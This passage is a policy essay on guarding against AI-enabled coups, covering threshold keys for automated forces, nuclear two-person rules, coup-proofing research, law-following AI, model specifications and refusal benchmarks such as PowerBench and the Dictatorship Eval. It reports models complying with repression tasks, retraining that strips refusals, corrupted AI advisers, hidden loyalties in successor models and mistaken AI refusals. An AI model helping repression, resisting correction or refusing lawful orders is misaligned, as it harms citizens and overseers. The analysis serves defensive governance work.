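Cryptographers have known how to build such locks since 1979, when Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among several people. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

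*y* = 7 + 3*x*,

and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require five people out of seven, use a curve with an *x*⁴ term, which takes five points to determine. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders, so that four shares reveal nothing at all about the secret.

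With Shamir's method, someone's computer has to combine the shares, and whoever controls that computer then has the whole secret. Newer schemes, called threshold signatures, avoid this by letting five holders sign an order together without anyone assembling the key. A drone could check the signature with a small program, but it would need up-to-date cryptography, given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

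ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, already uses a five-of-seven rule to protect the backup of the domain name system's master key. Seven volunteers from different countries hold shares of the backup, and five of them are needed to recover it. For routine signing, other volunteers travel to a secure building every few months. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, several of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who signed nine months of data in one session instead of the usual three months' worth. The decision was sensible and the staff made it in public, but it meant that in an emergency, independent holders gave their keys to the organisation they were supposed to check.

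### Five approvals out of seven

Suppose that each of *n* holders approves an order with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the order needs *k* approvals. It passes with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1−*p*)^(*n*−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. Let each of seven holders approve an unlawful order with probability 20% and a lawful one with probability 95%.

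| Approvals needed | Unlawful order passes | Lawful order passes | Lawful order passes if two holders are out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% | 99.98% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 99.6% | 77% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 96% | Never |
| 7 | 0.001% | 70% | Never |

Requiring five approvals looks like a good compromise. An unlawful order passes about once in 200 attempts, even though each holder has a one-in-five chance of approving it, and lawful orders almost always pass. But if an enemy kills two holders at the start of a war, nearly a quarter of lawful orders fail. Deputies could solve this, as long as the plotter doesn't choose them.

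The 0.5% depends on the holders deciding independently. If there is a 10% chance that one faction controls all seven, the unlawful order passes with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 ≈ 10%.

Adding holders barely reduces the risk. With 21 holders and 15 approvals needed, the risk is still 10%, because almost all of it comes from the chance that one faction controls every holder. Halving that chance cuts the risk to 5%.

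A faction doesn't need to control everyone to do harm. If it controls some of the seven and the rest still approve with probability 20%, the chances under a five-approval rule are:

| Holders the faction controls | Unlawful order passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 5 | 100% |

If the president's party names three holders, the rule is already much weaker than it looks. Raising the threshold to six would cut the 18% to 2.7%, but about one in 23 lawful orders would then fail.

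### Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

American missile crews have worked under a two-person rule since the 1960s. Two officers in an underground capsule have to turn their keys together, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires a second crew in another capsule, and other crews in the squadron can cancel a launch that only one crew has ordered. As with the off-switch, stopping a launch takes fewer people than starting one.

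The two-person rule protects against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the defense secretary has no veto. Launch crews check that the order is genuine but are not asked to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how an officer could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later forced him out. Giving an army of drones two-person crews would likewise not protect against a rogue president who commanded it.

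Successive checks can also be less independent than they seem. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Several crews should have inspected the missiles but assumed someone else already had.

A better model for AI is the dual-key control of Thor missiles, which Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The officers answered to different governments, so no single leader could order both to turn their keys.

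Forethought mentions another arrangement between the same countries, the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent before Hiroshima. But Britain had no key to the American bombs, and by 1948 the United States had negotiated an end to the promise. An ally could be a valuable key holder for military AI because a president can't dismiss a foreign official. Few countries would accept a foreign veto over their own defence, though they might accept one over the use of autonomous weapons against their own citizens.

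### Election bodies with members from both parties

Democracies also divide control between rivals. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that election supervisors need representatives of both parties, and gave the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, as an example. No party may hold more than three of its six seats. Most decisions take four votes, so neither party can make them without the other's support.

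Dividing control evenly can lead to deadlock. Three-to-three votes at the US Federal Election Commission have stopped many investigations, including some that the commission's own lawyers recommended. The commission also needs four members to do most of its work, and it lost that quorum in 2019, 2020 and 2025 when members left and nobody replaced them. A president who wanted to paralyse such a body could leave seats empty.

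The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens by default. If key holders can't agree whether to send drones into the capital, the drones stay where they are, which is usually the safer mistake. But if election officials can't agree to certify a result, the winner may be unable to take office.

Michigan came close to this in 2020. Each county has a board of two Republicans and two Democrats that certifies the vote. On 17 November the board for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, split two to two. After hours of angry public comment, the Republicans changed their votes and the board certified the result. President Trump phoned both of them that night, and the next day they tried to withdraw their votes, but it was too late. The state board, also evenly divided by party, certified Michigan's result on 23 November because one Republican, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted with the two Democrats.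 His party didn't nominate him for another term.

If the county board had stayed deadlocked, the state board would have taken over its work. Two years later, Michigan's voters amended the state constitution to make certifying the count a duty that board members have no discretion to refuse. Designers of AI controls could make a similar distinction by giving the parties sharing control wide discretion to block an attack on the country's own citizens, but hardly any to block the systems from recognising a new president.

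### What happens when rulers divide their armies

Rulers have long divided control of armed force, though mainly to protect themselves. In 1999 James Quinlivan described how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria kept armies separate from the regular one, often commanded by the ruler's relatives, and several security agencies that watched the soldiers and each other. Political scientists have since used data from many countries to test whether this practice, called counterbalancing, works.

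Dividing armed power among separate forces seems to make coups more likely to fail. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on countries' security forces with sixteen case studies and found that coup attempts succeed less often against rulers who divide power this way. The case studies suggested that this is mostly because some soldiers fight back, fearing that a new ruler might demote or disband their force. They gave less support to the explanation that officers from separate forces find it harder to plot together. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters succeed more often if they capture the leader, and that separate presidential guards make capture less likely.

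There is much less evidence that counterbalancing discourages coup attempts. De Bruin's later book finds that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new force, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. New militias and intelligence services account for the increase, while new presidential guards and militarised police make no significant difference. De Bruin thinks the risk rises because the regular army resents its new rivals, but can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

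Other researchers have found different results. Jin (2024) reports in *Coup-proofing* that a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell found no link between the number of capable ground forces and coup attempts or their success, but did find fewer attempts and fewer successful coups in countries with paramilitary forces. Jin also reviews research in which the risk of an attempt is lowest with about two equally strong forces. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that the most elaborate precautions stop a series of coups and give rulers time, but leave the underlying risk high. A review of De Bruin's book on the website of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes its author as "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups". The reviewer cites a study by Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, who tested 66 possible causes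 of coups in 164 countries and found that slow growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out.

Dividing an army can also make civil war more likely. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell, 2014) used data from 49 African states between 1970 and 2000 to estimate the chance that a new conflict with at least 25 battle deaths would begin in a given year. The last column assumes the risk stays constant for ten years.

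| Effective ground forces | Risk of a new conflict per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

Each extra force multiplies the odds of a new conflict by about 1.7, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.06 to 2.8. The estimate would also be too high if rulers build more forces because they expect a rebellion. Powell attributes the effect to rulers weakening the regular army and keeping their best troops at home. For example, Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, refused to send his elite division to fight invaders, while the air force accidentally bombed its own side. Powell (2017) adds that the danger depends on how much the ruler fears a coup, since a confident ruler can send the guards to the front.

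Failed coups can turn into wars too. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but they do so more often when a separate armed force is there to resist.

According to De Bruin, soldiers resist a coup because they fear that a new ruler will disband their unit and they will lose their jobs. Drones have no such motive, so a second automated force would help only if its human commanders were willing to use it or its designers had built it to resist. Counterbalancing also does little against an executive coup, because a force that guards the president against capture also makes the president harder to arrest. In Seoul, Yoon's security service blocked investigators who came to arrest him.

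The poor African states in Powell's data differ greatly from established democracies, whose regular armies already accept the constitution. Those democracies would gain little from creating a rival human army, and the resentment it caused could do harm. Dividing the keys to an automated force among several parties is safer in this respect because it doesn't require a second group of armed people.

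### Ways around the keys

A plotter's crudest option is to threaten the key holders. To pass an unlawful order under a five-of-seven rule, the plotter would have to threaten five people at about the same time, before any of them raised the alarm. This would be harder if the holders lived in different cities and had their own guards. They could also have a duress code, which looks like an approval but blocks the order and alerts the others. Secret voting would help too, because a plotter can't easily punish a refusal without knowing who refused. But secrecy would also protect a holder who had taken a bribe, so a compromise might be to publish the votes a year later.

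Key holders can be pressured without violence. The members of Michigan's boards faced public fury and phone calls from their party's leader, and one lost their post. Foreign officials or judges near retirement may resist such pressure better than politicians who need to win their next nomination.

Software flaws are a more serious problem because they can let an attacker bypass the holders. If every drone used the same program to check signatures, someone who found a flaw in it could send orders without any approvals. The checking program should therefore be as short as possible and run on separate hardware, and different parts of the force should use programs from different suppliers.

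The holders might also share a bad adviser. Suppose they all ask the same AI lawyer whether an order is legal, and there is a 5% chance that someone has corrupted it. If each holder then approves the unlawful order with probability 80%, it passes 85% of the time. The overall chance that the order passes rises from 0.5% to

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 4.7%,

about ten times as high, although nobody has bribed or threatened any of the holders. Giving them AI lawyers from different companies would cost very little.

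Physical possession of the machines may matter more than holding the keys to them. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for such weapons. Engineers later built the locks deep inside the warheads, so that tampering would ruin the weapon. But a lock mainly delays someone who has the weapon. When the Soviet Union collapsed, well over a thousand strategic warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, but many experts thought Ukrainian engineers could eventually have replaced the controls.

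Drones are easier to rewire than warheads, and a rebel garrison with its own technicians might need only a few days to do it. A country could store weapons, ammunition and control units in separate places under separate officers, so that seizing one depot would not give rebels usable weapons. AI models are even harder to protect, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips without the lock. Multi-party control of a model therefore works only if nobody, including the company's executives, can copy the weights off the machines that enforce it.

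### Speed in war

Generals will object that an army can't wait for five parties to approve its response during a missile attack. This objection is strong, and the evidence on divided armies supports it. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that precautions against coups make armies fight worse. Powell describes how Muammar Gaddafi, who feared a coup, kept reassigning and purging his commanders and didn't let the Libyan army form divisions in peacetime. The Libyan army lost to Chad in the 1980s, even though Chad had far weaker weapons.

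Commanders who think a lock will slow them down may also disable it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. President Eisenhower is known to have secretly given some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the president during an attack. A plotter could abuse such permission by faking an attack or cutting off contact with the president.

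Forethought concedes that protecting democracy achieves little if the democracy then loses to a foreign rival, and it prefers safeguards that barely reduce what an army can do. One option is to require approval for each mission rather than each shot. The parties sharing control could authorise weapons to defend a stretch of border for a month, and the weapons could then fire immediately at anything that crossed it. Ordering the weapons to leave the area would require new approval.

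The rules could also be stricter for domestic use than for use abroad. Forethought suggests geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in certain places. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. A foreign attack may require a decision within minutes, but sending armed robots into a parliament is rarely so urgent. An emergency override could therefore let the president act alone for a few hours against an attack from abroad, while keeping the domestic restrictions in place and alerting every key holder.

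An invasion would make it harder to keep a geofence that stops the army's drones from operating inside the country, because the army would then need them there. Ukraine, for example, has had to fight mostly on its own soil since 2022. The parties that control the fence could open it province by province and keep it closed around the capital for as long as possible. But a plotter might fake a reason to open it, and the satellite positioning signals it relies on are easy to jam or imitate.

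The same trade-off affects the off-switch. If a radio signal shuts down the drones, a plotter can jam it. Designers could instead make permission to operate expire, so that the drones stop unless enough holders renew it every twelve hours. Jamming the renewals would then stop a coup, but a foreign enemy could disarm the army the same way. Short permissions make sense for drones stationed near the seat of government, and much longer ones for those at the front.

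### Replacing the holders

Given enough time, a president who can dismiss key holders and appoint new ones could take control by replacing them, without threatening them or hacking their software. In February 2025 President Trump told Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who chaired the Federal Election Commission, that she was no longer a member. Weintraub replied that this wasn't a legal way to remove a commissioner, but the commission continued without her.

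Staggered terms slow this down. If seven holders served for seven years each and one retired every year, a president could replace four of them in a four-year term, one short of the five needed. By the earlier calculation, a president who controlled four holders would still have a 49% chance of passing an unlawful order. A second term would give the president all seven. It would therefore be safer if the courts, the legislature and the opposition filled most of the seats.

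The rule itself also has to be hard to change. The Pentagon can withdraw its own directives, so Forethought would like Congress to put limits on autonomous weapons into law, perhaps through the must-pass annual defence bill. A later Congress could repeal that law by a simple majority if the president agreed. Shulman wants any change to require a supermajority that includes several political factions, but under the US Constitution one Congress generally can't stop the next from changing an ordinary law.

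Software could restrict changes to the list of holders in a way the law can't. For example, the drones could reject a new list unless six of the seven current holders signed it. A president with a narrow majority in Congress couldn't then force a change, but neither could a newly elected government with a good reason for one. A court could order the holders to sign but couldn't sign for them, so these seven people would have more power over the army than the country's voters.

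Forethought sees the same danger in training powerful AI to defer completely to a committee, because the committee could then stage a coup itself. Countries can safely let a supreme court have the last word on the law partly because its power depends on other people's cooperation. If the judges announced that they would govern, soldiers would ignore them. If five key holders gave an equally absurd order, drones that checked only the signatures would carry it out.

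## AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If drones checked whether an order was legal as well as who had signed it, they could refuse an illegal order even from five key holders. Human soldiers in the United States already have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders. AI trained only to be useful to its user has no such duty, so developers would have to build it in.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the person they serve. A henchman working for a tax official might refuse to help with a theft because auditors would probably notice. It would have less reason to refuse to help with a coup, because plotters who win also control the police and prosecutors.

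Earlier writers mostly imagined translating laws into computer code, which might work for speed limits but hardly for a constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI models can now read statutes and court rulings in ordinary language and check whether the law has changed. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in a sensitive government role would first have to show that it obeys the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that an agent must obey the law even when someone instructs it not to.

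The proposal matters most in government, where legal immunities often prevent people from suing officials or the state over their use of AI. O'Keefe and colleagues would concentrate on the constitution, criminal law and the basic rules about harming others. They might also let AI take some legal risks, since a system that stopped at every legal doubt would be useless.

An AI system that obeys the law could still follow harmful orders. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software, and that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Investigating 100,000 of the president's critics could be an example, because each investigation might be legal on its own.

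Law-following AI also offers little protection against backsliding, in which a government changes the law before using its new powers. Even in a sudden coup, the plotters may issue orders that look lawful. Yoon's martial law decree banned the National Assembly's activities, and an AI system that treated every official decree as valid would have helped enforce it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

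A model specification is a developer's written description of how its AI should behave. The developer can have AI models use the specification to write and grade many sample answers, then train the new model to give the kind of answer that scores well. The habits the model learns this way may fail in situations unlike those in its training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

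*Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out the company's approach to such refusals. Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help seize power, so it wants Claude to refuse as they might have. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

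Claude's constitution tells Claude to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, as in an election, whether courts and the press can still hold the person seeking power to account, and whether that person is acting openly. It also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, including helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

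OpenAI's specification relies more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's "root" rules come first, and neither users nor businesses that build on its models can override them. Some of these rules are meant to stop the models from breaking the law. OpenAI also has red lines against using its models for persecution, for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. The red lines don't mention coups, but most coups would cross at least one. The 2025 version of the specification also forbids messages designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, which would rule out the personalised propaganda that worries Rozenshtein.

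In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026, built around five values that include faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking fundamentally the same. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society.

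Both documents should lead a model to refuse an obvious coup, but they could produce different results if the plot breaks no clear rule. Claude might still refuse because the plan looks illegitimate, but outsiders would find its behavior harder to predict. OpenAI's approach is more predictable, but a plotter with good lawyers might find a way around its rules.

Either company can rewrite its document. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, not those it trains for specialised uses, and OpenAI says the public version of its document may leave out some details.

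Refusal training can also protect a dictatorship. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government.

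In Fearon's model, citizens can resist a ruler only if they act together, so these AI systems refused the kind of help protesters would need most. China requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, though Liu and colleagues can't show that this rule caused the refusals.

### PowerBench

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. The researchers wrote 576 requests set in places such as offices, markets and governments, and sent each one to 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. They also wrote 192 comparison requests, such as asking how a type of scam works, that were unrelated to gaining or losing power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

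| What the user wants | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a society | 41.3% |
| Something unrelated to power (comparison) | 20.3% |

None of the requests behind the 23.6% figure involved illegal means, and many were things people do at work, such as trying to get a promotion that would displace a manager. A law-following AI should help with many of them, so the figure doesn't mean that the models would help with three-quarters of coups.

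More encouragingly, the models refused three times as often when a whole society would lose power as when one person would. Refusals of the comparison requests showed no such trend, so the models seem to have responded to the size of the power grab, not just to how dramatic the request sounded.

The average refusal rate across 24 models is also a poor guide to what a plotter would face, because a plotter can choose the model that refuses least. Refusal rates for requests about power ranged from 1% to 35%.

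The models' odds of refusing to help take power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This could make it harder for a plotter's AI to recruit other AI systems, unless it pretended to be human. Martorell and colleagues tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but in a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on made refusals less common.

### The Dictatorship Eval

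In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall asked models for things that were much more clearly wrong, such as systems to persecute dissidents. He tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, some about governments and others about AI companies. The requests ranged from blunt demands to ordinary office or programming tasks that served the same purpose. AI judges scored each answer from one to five, and Hall counted a four or five as resistance.

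Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When a request was spread over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted, but DeepSeek complied every time.

The models had learned to refuse repressive requests, but all five almost always did what Hall asked when the task was routine work on existing software. They did so even though the code plainly showed that the software was for repression. A few answers raised concerns but completed the task anyway.

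Anthropic later adopted the test under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that the safety report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8 (its system card) showed further improvement, and that Mythos seemed to do better still. But the newsletter says Anthropic uses the test in training, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with its scenarios. Hall wants new scenarios that developers can't see in advance.

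### From chatbots to military systems

Neither test shows much about how an army's AI would behave. An artillery officer couldn't use a model that refuses to discuss weapons, so a military version would have to drop many of a public chatbot's refusals. It might also follow a different specification. Simpler weapons may run small programs that recognise vehicles but can't interpret a constitution, so only outside controls, such as keys and geofences, could stop them from carrying out an unlawful order.

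A person testing a chatbot describes a whole plan in words, whereas a drone might receive only a map position and a type of target. The order might not identify the building as a parliament or the people inside as legislators.

Suppose a coup requires 50 separate tasks, and the AI has a 5% chance of recognising the purpose of each. It would then refuse at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

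If an AI refuses a task, the plotter could reword it, give it to another model or have a person do it. Refusals would be good protection if one were enough to stop the plot, even though the AI rarely understood what it was doing. A human officer who refuses may also warn colleagues, while an AI's refusal might appear only in a log that the plotter's staff control. The 92% therefore matters only if someone outside the plot learns of the refusals.

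A plotter could also tell the AI that the operation is an exercise. Mowshowitz quotes a new root rule in OpenAI's specification that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation. That would help, but the rule has an exception for explicit instructions to the contrary.

A better test would send orders to the actual military system through its normal channels, with a simulated coup hidden among routine work. Commanders would have to allow the test, and the system might still detect it.

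### When president, parliament and court all claim to be lawful

Refusing an unlawful order is hardest when the authorities disagree about who is breaking the law. On 21 September 1993, Russian President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree. The Constitutional Court ruled that night that he had violated the constitution, and parliament named Vice-President Alexander Rutskoi acting president. Yeltsin argued that voters had expressed confidence in him in a referendum that April, whereas the parliament dated from Soviet times and kept rewriting the constitution. Defence Minister Pavel Grachev asked for a written order before tanks shelled the parliament building on 4 October. Officially, nearly 150 people died in the crisis.

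If AI had controlled those tanks, it would have needed a rule for deciding whom to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how law-following AI should act when the law is uncertain. The AI could defer to a court, predict how competent lawyers with no stake in the result would read the law in good faith, or use its own judgement about what is right. The table applies these rules to Russia and two other crises.

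| Rule for the AI | Russia, 1993 | Honduras, 2009 | Venezuela, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to a court | Refuses to shell parliament | Arrests the president | Helps the court take over the legislature's powers |
| Predict a good-faith reading | Refuses to shell parliament, at least at first | Refuses to expel the president from the country | Refuses to help the court |
| Use its own judgement | Depends on its training | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |

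Deferring to a court is a simple rule, and others can easily check whether the AI has followed it. The rule would have worked against Yeltsin. But in Honduras the Supreme Court ordered the army to arrest President Manuel Zelaya, and soldiers flew him to Costa Rica in what the UN General Assembly condemned as a coup. In Venezuela a supreme court full of government loyalists said it would take over the legislature's powers, though it backed down within days. If military AI systems obeyed courts automatically, plotters would try even harder to control the judges.

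An AI that predicts how fair-minded lawyers would read the law does better in these cases. Russia's constitution said that a president who used the powers of the office to dissolve an elected body would lose them at once, and the Honduran constitution forbade expelling a citizen. But the lawyers are imaginary, so they can't confirm that the AI's prediction is correct, and their answer would depend on facts that a president's staff could falsify. Facts can also change during a crisis. On 3 October armed supporters of the Russian parliament attacked Moscow's television centre. A fair-minded lawyer might have said that the army could defend it, even on the orders of a president who had broken the constitution.

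The AI's own judgement is the least predictable guide to which orders it should refuse. In 1993, many Western governments considered Yeltsin the better hope for democracy. A model that had picked up this view in training might have obeyed his order to attack, while another company's model might have defended the parliament. Through their training choices, the companies would then have helped decide who governed Russia.

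Under OpenAI's 2025 specification, a model should do nothing when two root rules conflict. Doing nothing suits tanks outside a parliament, because a plotter usually needs them to move, but it doesn't suit every case. On 6 January 2021, the US Capitol needed armed protection, and a force that stayed in its barracks would have helped the attackers. Systems that pay pensions or run hospitals should also keep working during a dispute over who is president.

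Another option is to let AI use force inside the country only if a court has approved it and the AI predicts that a good-faith reader of the law would agree it is lawful. Suppose a plotter controls the court 30% of the time and the AI misreads the law 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, an unlawful order gets through 3% of the time. If the court and the AI each wrongly block 10% of lawful orders, also independently, together they block 19%. A country might accept that error rate for orders to send tanks into its own capital, but not for orders to defend its border.

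### Retraining a system that refuses

A plotter whose AI refuses an order can try to retrain it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a little further training can remove a model's refusals. So Shulman's machine, which won't overthrow democracy but lets someone reprogram it to do so, would only delay a plotter.

A refusal could stop a coup even if it only caused a delay. If it took three weeks to retrain an army's AI, test it and install it everywhere, a plotter who met a refusal on the night of the coup would not have time to replace the AI. But a careful plotter would prepare an obedient version months earlier and install it just before the coup.

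Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants its models to fight retraining. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stop helping if someone has stolen it or is retraining it without authority, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or try to escape. OpenAI's new specification requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, according to Mowshowitz. These rules are sensible because a model that could resist retraining by a plotter could also resist engineers trying to correct a dangerous fault. But they mean that protection against illegal retraining has to come from outside the model.

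Weapons could reject any model whose fingerprint is not on an approved list, and changing the list could require approval from several parties. People outside the chain of command could test every new version to see whether it still refuses unlawful orders.

The AI systems that do the retraining could also refuse to take part without proof that it was authorized. That would matter most at a company that had replaced its engineers with AI. OpenAI's new specification forbids models from getting around a prohibition by delegating the work, so a model that isn't allowed to help with a coup shouldn't train another model to help with one either.

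### The danger of AI that can disobey

An army that installs AI able to refuse orders gives up some control over its weapons. A system with the wrong goals might refuse for reasons of its own, and commanders could mistake this for respect for the law. An enemy might use a forged court ruling to trick the system into refusing orders. Thousands of copies could also refuse at the same moment, whereas human soldiers usually differ in how they respond to an order.

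Mistaken refusals would probably be far more common than justified ones. Suppose an army gives its AI a million orders a year, and the AI wrongly refuses one lawful order in 100,000, or about ten a year. If a plotter orders a coup once every ten years and the AI always refuses, about 99% of refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would get used to overriding refusals, and a plotter could use the same override.

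Limiting refusal to the most dangerous orders would make mistaken refusals much rarer. If the AI checked only the 1,000 orders a year to use force inside the country, it would wrongly refuse one order in a century. About ten out of eleven refusals would then be justified, so people would have good reason to take each one seriously.

The AI can also refuse without taking control. It could decline openly, explain why, leave the task to people and accept being switched off. Anthropic's constitution prescribes roughly this kind of conscientious objection. An AI that arrested the president would be much more dangerous, even if the arrest was justified. The AI should therefore never use force against one side on its own judgement, though it may withhold force on that basis.

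Human armies can function even if soldiers disobey some orders. Since 1956, German law has forbidden soldiers to obey an order that would make them commit a crime, and Germany still has a working army. The comparison is imperfect because a general can replace one soldier who refuses but might have no replacement for an entire automated force. An army could address this by keeping some human units, or by letting several independent parties jointly overrule the AI.

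Hall describes a different worry, that private companies could start dictating to elected governments if they decide which requests their models refuse. A request to moderate online content might be ordinary administration or the beginning of repression, and the model often can't distinguish the two. Law-following AI partly addresses this worry because a legislature writes the law and courts can interpret it. But where the law is vague, the developer's training still influences how the AI interprets it.

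### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and on 26 February Amodei refused.

The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Hall reports that he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order. Within hours of Trump's announcement, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal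 ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but the company accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the ban and the label, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel label imposed under another law.

The Pentagon reasonably argued that voters don't elect Anthropic's executives, and that a supplier that can veto military operations has a kind of power democracies normally give to governments. But the phrase "all lawful purposes" does little to limit the Pentagon if its own lawyers decide what is lawful. Anthropic feared that the law did not yet address what AI surveillance could do.

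Contracts are a weak protection against a coup, partly because a government can change suppliers. A plotter who needs 500 people to cooperate fails if one of them reports the plot, but a government that needs only one AI supplier succeeds if any of them agrees. If there are four capable companies and each has a 50% chance of refusing the government's terms, the chance that at least one accepts is

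1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94%.

More competition therefore makes it easier for a government to escape a company's restrictions, even though it helps against hidden loyalties and exclusive access.

A company may also be unable to tell whether the military is following the contract. Amodei said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in a disputed American strike on Iran. Even if a company discovered a violation during a coup, it could only sue or try to cut off the service, and the White House's June memorandum aims to prevent such cutoffs.

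Because Anthropic refused openly, the public and legislators learned, long before anyone had built an automated army, that the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its AI. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two restrictions into law, the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by choosing another supplier.

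## Oversight of the agencies and companies that hold the systems

A law against AI mass surveillance would do little good if nobody outside the Pentagon could find out how the Pentagon was using AI. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep data on how officials use their models, and that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to check for themselves. It is also hard for outsiders to see what the companies are doing. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had any real insight into what unreleased models could do.

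### What outsiders need to see

Forethought wants AI companies to reveal what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use. A model that a company uses only for internal AI research could still build a secret loyalty into the models it releases. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would address part of this. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, track how well AI systems can develop their own successors.

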